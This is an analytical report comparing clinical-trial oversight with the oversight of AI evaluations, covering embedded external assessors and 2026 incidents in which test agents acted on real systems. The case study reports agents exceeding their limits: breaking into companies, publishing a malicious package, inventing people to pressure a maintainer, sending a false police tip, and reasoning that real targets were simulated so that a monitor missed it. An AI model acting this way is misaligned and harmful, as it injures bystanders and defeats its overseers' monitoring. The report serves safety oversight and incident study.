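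Human reviewers are slower, but the operator can slow the agent down to match them. Let *r* be the number of irreversible actions per hour, *d* the hours that pass before anyone can stop the agent, and *p* the chance that each action does harm once something has gone wrong. The expected number of harmful actions before the halt is

$$r \times d \times p$$

Suppose a fault makes one in ten of the agent's irreversible actions harmful, and the operator will accept at most 0.05 expected harms before a halt. If reviewers may take 12 hours to respond overnight, the agent can take only one irreversible action a day. If someone is always available to respond within 15 minutes, it can take two an hour. An automatic halt that works in ten seconds would allow 180 an hour, provided the software detects the fault.

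A register of tests would let outsiders see those that went badly elsewhere, so they could discount one developer's lucky clean record. The European AI Act, as adopted in 2024, makes providers register real-world tests of many high-risk systems, but the public can see an entry only if the provider agrees.

### The embedded assessors of 2026

AI companies have let outsiders test their models for years, often just before release. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), by the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, argues that this is too late because a model can do harm while the company is still using it internally. The danger also depends on the company's monitoring and on how staff respond to warnings, which a test of the finished model doesn't show. And a model may behave differently if it recognises the test.

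Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). This included the raw reasoning text those models write before answering. The next step was to put evaluators inside the companies, which Anthropic committed to in September. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" the same month, after details emerged of an attack by OpenAI's agents on another company.

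Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that a METR team had begun work. The team's six members have company equipment, office space and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR publishes its own findings, and Anthropic can't veto them. Anthropic can require redactions in categories fixed beforehand, such as customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture, according to Сизов's Ukrainian news report *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026). METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

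Those terms are stricter on the company than earlier ones. When METR reviewed part of Anthropic's August risk report, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, though METR could disclose that redactions had been made. METR still disagreed publicly with the company in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It accepted that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. In a May review of an earlier report, METR (2026) had said it expected Anthropic to revise the public version in line with its updated review. An outside reviewer can evidently influence what a company writes without having the power to order changes.

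On 16 November, OpenAI named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, published its terms in detail, and they are narrower than METR's at Anthropic.

| | Data monitoring committee | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Results for each treatment, as the charter specifies | Internal tools, roughly as the company's own risk staff have | A handful of models and selected evaluations; OpenAI decides on requests for more |
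| Length | The whole trial | Ongoing | Six weeks from early December |
| Publication | Normally none during the trial | Its own reports, with redactions in preset categories | Its own report, with possible redactions and nothing on internal-only models |
| Power to halt | None; advises the sponsor | None announced | None in the published terms |

Transluce writes in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's. It takes no payment, but OpenAI must approve the staff it sends. It also cannot publish results about internal-only models. If some of the worst risks arise before release, as Apollo Research argues, the public may learn least about the models that pose them. Transluce will give its complete findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and can take disputes directly to that committee.

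Apollo Research is sending six people to OpenAI for four months (*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). They will look for signs that models subvert the company's controls and examine whether training encourages this. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes further terms. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what an OpenAI employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so.

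METR's work at OpenAI begins with the company's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. METR sets its own priorities within that run. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks this resembles contract work. He welcomes the programme because nobody forced OpenAI to do it, but says it falls short of Altman's promise.

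Other critics make the same complaint. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal chat. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who isn't on an approved list. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to others, that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

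Like a trial's monitoring committee, the assessors can only advise a halt. They can publish more freely, since a monitoring committee normally works in secret. But the committee knows more about the results than the trial's sponsor does, while the assessors know far less than the AI company, which decides what most of them see. The sponsor has also accepted a stopping rule in advance and answers to a regulator that can halt the trial. An assessor who finds something alarming at an AI company may have to persuade the executives who want the work to continue.

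### Slow, uneven and hard to prove useful

Many researchers would be dismayed to see ethics committees used as a model. In 2006, Lee Green and colleagues described seeking approval for one low-risk study of how 43 American veterans' clinics followed guidelines on high blood pressure. Of the local committees' decisions, 31 required full review, ten allowed a faster review, one exempted the study and one rejected it as too dangerous. Approval took about 4,680 hours of staff time over 19 months. Since 2020, American rules have required a single committee to review most federally funded studies at several sites. This prevents contradictory decisions, but it also removes the chance that one committee will notice what another missed.

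As Mollen concedes, there is little evidence that committees prevent harm. Committees approved both the London and the Rennes trials. But good evidence would be almost impossible to get for rare disasters. If review halved the chance of a catastrophe from 1 in 10,000 trials to 1 in 20,000, researchers would have to follow about 470,000 trials with review and as many without to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. One survey that Baas and colleagues cite covered only 54,752 registered trials. We can therefore infer little from the lack of proof about whether review prevents catastrophes. But since review is certain to cause delay and may not bring any benefit, reviewers have a reason to concentrate on irreversible actions and leave harmless ones alone.

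Speed is a more serious objection for software, since an agent can take millions of actions between two committee meetings. Tomašev and colleagues doubt that the ways human scientists coordinate, such as meetings and informal trust, can keep up with AI agents that run their own research. They suggest that agents may need machine-readable contracts and records that software can check. Such checks could work for exact limits, such as a number of messages or a sum of money. Software can't settle whether two dissenting toxicologists are reasonable, so an agent whose next step depends on such a question would have to wait.

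### When the company still decides

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR lacks the independence, staff and authority to restrain the company. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. He adds that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. The October terms, which appeared a month after he wrote, answer only part of this criticism, because METR can now publish without a veto but still can't make the company stop.

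Funding could further weaken evaluators' independence. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says there is no settled way to fund embedded evaluation. Anthropic and Accenture, a consultancy, each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. Trial sponsors also pay their monitoring committees, but a doctor who earns a modest fee for a few meetings can displease the sponsor without losing much, whereas a firm with a billion-dollar business at stake might find that harder.

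One remedy would be to make an agent's permission to take irreversible actions expire every week unless the independent reviewers renewed it, with software outside the agent's control enforcing the expiry. The company could still overrule the reviewers, but only deliberately, and the reviewers could make that public. Under European law, by contrast, a regulator's silence can count as approval for some real-world tests. Expiry is an inference from trial practice, and it would suit an email agent better than a hospital program whose patients would still need treatment after the permission lapsed. The company could also change the arrangement later, and only a regulator could prevent that.

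Reviewers also need something definite to check. *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra (2026), warns that talk of auditing AI companies is premature, because there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control, and a model may have learned to do well on the tests. Irene Solaiman of the AI company Hugging Face likewise says that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access, EconoTimes reported. The objection is weaker for narrower questions, such as whether an agent stayed within its protocol. A reviewer can count the messages the agent sent, the drugs it prescribed outside the approved list and the minutes it took to stop, without first working out what it was trying to do.

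## A test case: AI agents that acted on real systems during evaluations in 2026

In 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, each found that AI agents had acted on strangers' computer systems during evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do and how it tends to behave. These evaluations resembled early drug trials because the testers ran an unfamiliar agent partly to find out what it would do, and other people bore some of the risk. Neither Anthropic nor AISI reported any injuries, so the cases are more useful for studying procedure than for judging how severe the harm could be.

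### What the agents did

Most of the incidents happened in capture-the-flag exercises, in which an agent has to break into a simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of data. The testers had switched off the filters that stop released models from helping with cyberattacks, because they wanted to measure everything the models could do.

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a sealed test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reports that on 23 July Anthropic began to search its own records and stopped all its cyber evaluations. By 24 July it had found three incidents, all in tests built by an outside company, Irregular. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access,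 but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

In the first incident, the fictional target shared its name with a real company. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 broke into the real company's systems and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In the second, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public library. The package stayed up for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. The model used information it gathered from one of them to enter a security company's systems. In the third, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it identified the company as real.

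AISI also had an incident that week, which it disclosed on 4 August. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a cyber challenge by seven models. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access. In ten of the runs, agents took 19 actions against real people or organisations, and Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of those actions. In the worst case, it tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer, who refused the code. One agent also left public messages offering to cooperate with others, and later agents used accounts it left behind.

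On 9 September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth break-in, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The model had altered settings and read personal information, according to OffSeq's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* (2026). It had also tried to abandon its task when it couldn't reach its intended target.

A month later, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described milder cases, some of them on American government websites. In one, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July it reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder and submitted a tip, posing as a witness. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reported that the tip mentioned someone "matching the description",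 though the website gave none. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), police later found the tip in the site's records, marked as spam and never forwarded.

### What could be repaired

Some of the damage was repairable. The library's security systems removed the malicious package, and AISI worked with GitHub, which hosts the open-source project, to remove what the agent had left there. A company can close the security gap an agent used and change its passwords.

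Nobody can undo the reading of private data. In Waghmare and Sufi's scheme, sending such data to an outsider is irreversible (class R4), and the database rows and personal information in these incidents seem to belong in that class. If the only copies are in test logs, deleting them limits the harm, but the people concerned have to trust that there are no other copies. Anthropic disclosed in September, but not in July, that Opus 4.7 had also deleted records at the company it attacked. Whether that damage was permanent depends on whether the company had a backup.

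The rejected code and the false tip were near misses. If the maintainer had accepted the code, the project's users could have run it before anyone noticed. If detectives had followed the tip, they might have wasted time or suspected the wrong person. Anthropic wrote that the cases in its October report had "minimal real-world impact", which is true of the outcome in Philadelphia, but partly because of a spam filter. AISI was franker about its own case, writing that the margin between failure and success was sometimes narrow and depended on alert people.

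### Exposure by accident and by choice

In the tests that Irregular built, a mistake exposed outsiders to risk, as if a pharmacist had dispensed a trial drug to someone who had never enrolled. Nobody had weighed that risk, because Anthropic and Irregular both thought the environment was sealed. AISI and the designers of the web-page test chose to expose outsiders, so they could have weighed the risk beforehand.

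AISI allowed internet access so that agents could download tools, and because a human attacker would have the internet too. It had judged the risk acceptable for earlier generations of models and admits that it was too slow to reconsider as models improved. An ethics committee reviews a running trial at intervals partly to catch this kind of lapse. AISI also says it already used finer network controls in all its other evaluations, so it had a way to let agents download tools without giving them access to the whole internet.

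The table sets the cases against the steps of a trial.

| Step | Tests built by Irregular | AISI's test | Web-page test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior approval | Anthropic mentions none in its July report | AISI's own judgment, made for earlier models | Unclear |
| Could a sealed test have answered the question? | Yes, the tests were meant to be sealed | In part | Probably, with saved copies of the pages |
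| Bystanders' consent | None | None | None |
| First exposure | No small first stage mentioned | 122 runs, some at the same time | Randomly chosen live pages |
| Monitoring | Mostly samples of transcripts, checked afterwards | General security monitoring | Nothing that caught the tip |
| What led to discovery | Another company's disclosure | An alert about unusual data transfers | Anthropic found it in its test logs |
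| Delay before discovery | About three months for the earliest of the first three, over six for the fourth | Up to three days | 72 days |

The testers could not get consent in any of the three cases, because nobody knew in advance whom the agents would affect. They therefore had to keep the risk to outsiders close to zero, and only a sealed test environment or a working monitor could have done that.

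The web-page test relied on instructions instead. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic had barred the model from signing in, opening accounts, giving personal details, buying things or sending anything destructive, but had not barred it from submitting forms. Whoever wrote the list had evidently not considered that a harmless-looking sentence submitted through a form could mislead a murder investigation.

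Better instructions would have helped only somewhat. Anthropic replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run with an added reminder to leave alone any system not named in the task. The model stopped at once in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% when the reminder came three turns earlier. An agent that runs for hours will take far more than three turns after reading its instructions.

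### When somebody could have stopped them

None of the discoveries came from a stopping rule written for the test. AISI's alert came closest. Once its security team saw the unusual transfers on the morning of 28 July, it ended every run and isolated the machines within an hour. But the agents' unauthorized actions had begun on 25 July, and the monitoring that detected them was not designed to watch the evaluation.

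At Anthropic, a human had plenty of time to intervene, since each run involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. Mythos 5 reached the real internet at about its 30th action and published the malicious package at about its 1,400th. A rule that halted the run on first contact with any outside system would have stopped it more than 1,300 actions before it published the package. Such a rule treats a breach of scope as enough reason to stop, just as the hospital would stop its program if it gave an adult drug to an infant.

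Anthropic later found that its new live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, reliably caught the behaviour in these incidents. Another set of monitors, which read the model's written reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident. The model had repeatedly written that the internet it was using was simulated, and the monitor made the same mistake. Monitors could also check for evidence of an outside connection, which doesn't depend on what the model writes.

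The research model's decision to stop by itself is weak reassurance, because when Anthropic replayed the run from the moment the model recognised a real company, it backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays. Changing the instructions so that the model could end a broken task without penalty worked better. It then gave up in every replay within four turns of finding that its target had gone offline. The agents had originally been given an impossible task and no way out of it, whereas trial subjects can withdraw and their doctors can take them off a treatment.

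After discovering the incidents, Anthropic took several more days to notify those affected. According to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), it found the false tip on 28 September and told the police on 7 October, nine days after the discovery and 81 days after the event. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reported that police criticised the company for the delay. Anthropic contacted the companies affected by the first three break-ins three days after identifying the incidents. The first two it reached had not noticed anything and might never have known without Anthropic's search.

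### What a pilot would have shown

Anthropic's first search covered 141,006 runs and found three incidents, or about one in 47,000. Suppose the company had started small, with a pilot of 3,000 runs at that rate. The chance that the pilot would have shown nothing is

$$\left(1-\frac{3}{141{,}006}\right)^{3000} \approx 0.94$$

or 94%. Counting the six runs involved instead of the three incidents lowers this to 88%. By the 3/*n* rule, a pilot would have needed about 141,000 runs to have a 95% chance of including an incident, which is as many as the whole search covered.

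This calculation treats all the runs as equally exposed, but they were not. Most environments presumably had no open connection, and a model in a sealed one couldn't have attacked a third party. Anthropic doesn't say in its July report how many runs were open. If 600 were, the six that went wrong would be 1% of them, and a pilot of 300 open runs would have had about a 95% chance of revealing the problem. A pilot of 3,000 runs drawn from the whole set would have included only about 13 open ones. A small pilot in the riskiest setting can therefore be much more likely to reveal a problem than a large one spread over all settings.

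The count was also incomplete because the first search had missed a batch of transcripts. SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic found them while gathering material for METR's independent investigation. Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found no further incidents as serious as the four. The resulting rate of about one in 120 million transcripts is a poor measure of the danger, since many of the added transcripts had nothing to do with hacking.

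AISI's test was different. Mythos 5 went out of scope in nine of its 43 runs, as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms, or 21%. At that rate, ten runs would have included at least one such case with a probability of

$$1-\left(\frac{34}{43}\right)^{10} \approx 0.90$$

If AISI had paused after ten runs to read the transcripts, it would probably have found the problem before the other 33 runs of that model. The chance of finding it might be somewhat lower than it would be if the runs were independent, because later agents used what earlier ones had left behind. A pilot would still have exposed strangers to those ten runs.

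In the Irregular tests, testers could have found the fault without a pilot by trying to reach an outside website from each machine in the environment before they let a model in.

### Pausing and restarting

Anthropic and AISI both stopped their tests before they understood what had gone wrong, as a trial sponsor should after an unexplained serious reaction. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, and AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), published on 1 October, describe how each organisation restarted its tests.

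| Activity | Conditions for restarting | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's internal cyber tests | Live blocking of escapes, a search of recent transcripts, stronger isolation for risky tests | Running by 31 August |
| Outside cyber tests of Anthropic's unreleased models | New rules for the testers | Running by 31 August |
| Anthropic's riskier training environments | Live blocking, plus manual review or a better monitor for some | Most running by 31 August, some still closed |
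| AISI's highest-risk cyber tests | Tighter internet controls, live monitoring, redesigned tests | Most evaluation work resuming by 1 October |
| Live internet in Anthropic's internal evaluations | Confirmation that monitoring reliably catches such behaviour | Off as of 9 October |

The third row covers reinforcement learning, so Anthropic adapted the monitor there to avoid teaching models to evade it.

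Under the rules for outside testers, tests run without internet access by default, and testers check that the environment is isolated before every evaluation. They first ask the model to try to break out, under close supervision, and confirm that the task can be solved. Prompts must state limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as facts about the environment, which may turn out to be false. A monitor watches throughout, ends any run that goes outside its scope and alerts a person.

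Anthropic and AISI set their own conditions for restarting and decided for themselves when they had met them, though AISI had support from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. Anthropic resumed its cyber tests while it was still planning METR's independent review. By contrast, a drug company under a clinical hold has to satisfy the regulator before it can resume, and Waymo has to satisfy California's DMV.

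Anthropic also resumed before it had finished working out the cause. In July, it had called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the model, because the models wrote that their targets were simulated. It withdrew that judgment in September. When separate copies of Mythos 5 were shown each piece of evidence by itself, they judged that 79% of the evidence came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly identified about 1% of it as real. Anthropic now thinks the model's reasoning was biased towards conclusions that let it continue.

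Restarting tests before the cause of an incident is known is defensible if the new precautions work whatever the cause. AISI (2026) takes this view of its own tests, and writes that environments must prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected. Sealing the test environment off from real systems can do this, but somebody independent should check the seal, because the July incidents began with two organisations both wrongly believing that an environment was sealed.

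The August measures also concentrated on cyber tests and training, while ordinary evaluations could still use the live internet. Europa Press' *Anthropic desconecta de internet sus evaluaciones de IA* (2026) reported that Anthropic did not cut that access for all internal evaluations until October. CAST's researchers responded in a similarly narrow way when they kept testing a third heart drug. The comparison is a little unfair to Anthropic, since the false tip came before any of the pauses. Still, the first restrictions covered the kinds of test that had already gone wrong, but the wider problem was that agents could reach strangers.

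### What testers would lose by stopping

Anthropic and AISI both argue that somebody has to run tests like these. Nobody knows what a new model can do until someone tries it, and if testers leave the filters on, they measure the filters as well as the model. A dangerous ability that no tester has looked for may first appear when a user or a criminal is running the model. Testing matters even for rare behaviour, because something that happens once in 47,000 runs would happen about 21 times in a million uses after release if nothing blocked it. Anthropic found that the filters on one of its released models would have blocked the three main break-ins, but it could hardly have checked this without first seeing the attacks.

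The incidents revealed behaviour that earlier checks had missed. Anthropic admits that its pre-release tests gave no warning of such serious misbehaviour. AISI had never before seen an agent try so plainly to deceive real people without being specifically prompted to.

This argument supports testing in general more strongly than testing on the open internet, because once researchers knew what to look for, they could reproduce much of the behaviour in simulation. In Anthropic's simulated version of a capture-the-flag task with no permitted solution, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models about 30%. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes a similar test of an OpenAI model before its release. In that test, another program simulated the result of every action, so the model's attacks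 reached nobody. The model attacked out-of-bounds targets more often than two earlier OpenAI models had.

Results from simulations are harder to interpret, though. Anthropic's newer models took harmful actions only after writing that their surroundings were simulated, so the company is unsure how they would act in reality. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reduce this doubt a little in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. They found that Mythos 5 frequently attacked even when, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. They advise testers to take bad behaviour seriously even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

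By December, AISI was again testing the strongest models on hard cyber exercises. Kovacs (2026) reports in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* that OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra beat the most difficult one AISI had built. AISI no longer provided open internet access by default in such tests, yet it still discovered dangerous abilities. Where a question requires live systems, testers could look for organisations willing to serve as targets, much as companies already hire people to try to break into their networks. They could weigh the risk and consent to it, but their consent would protect nobody else unless software kept the agent inside the systems those organisations had offered.
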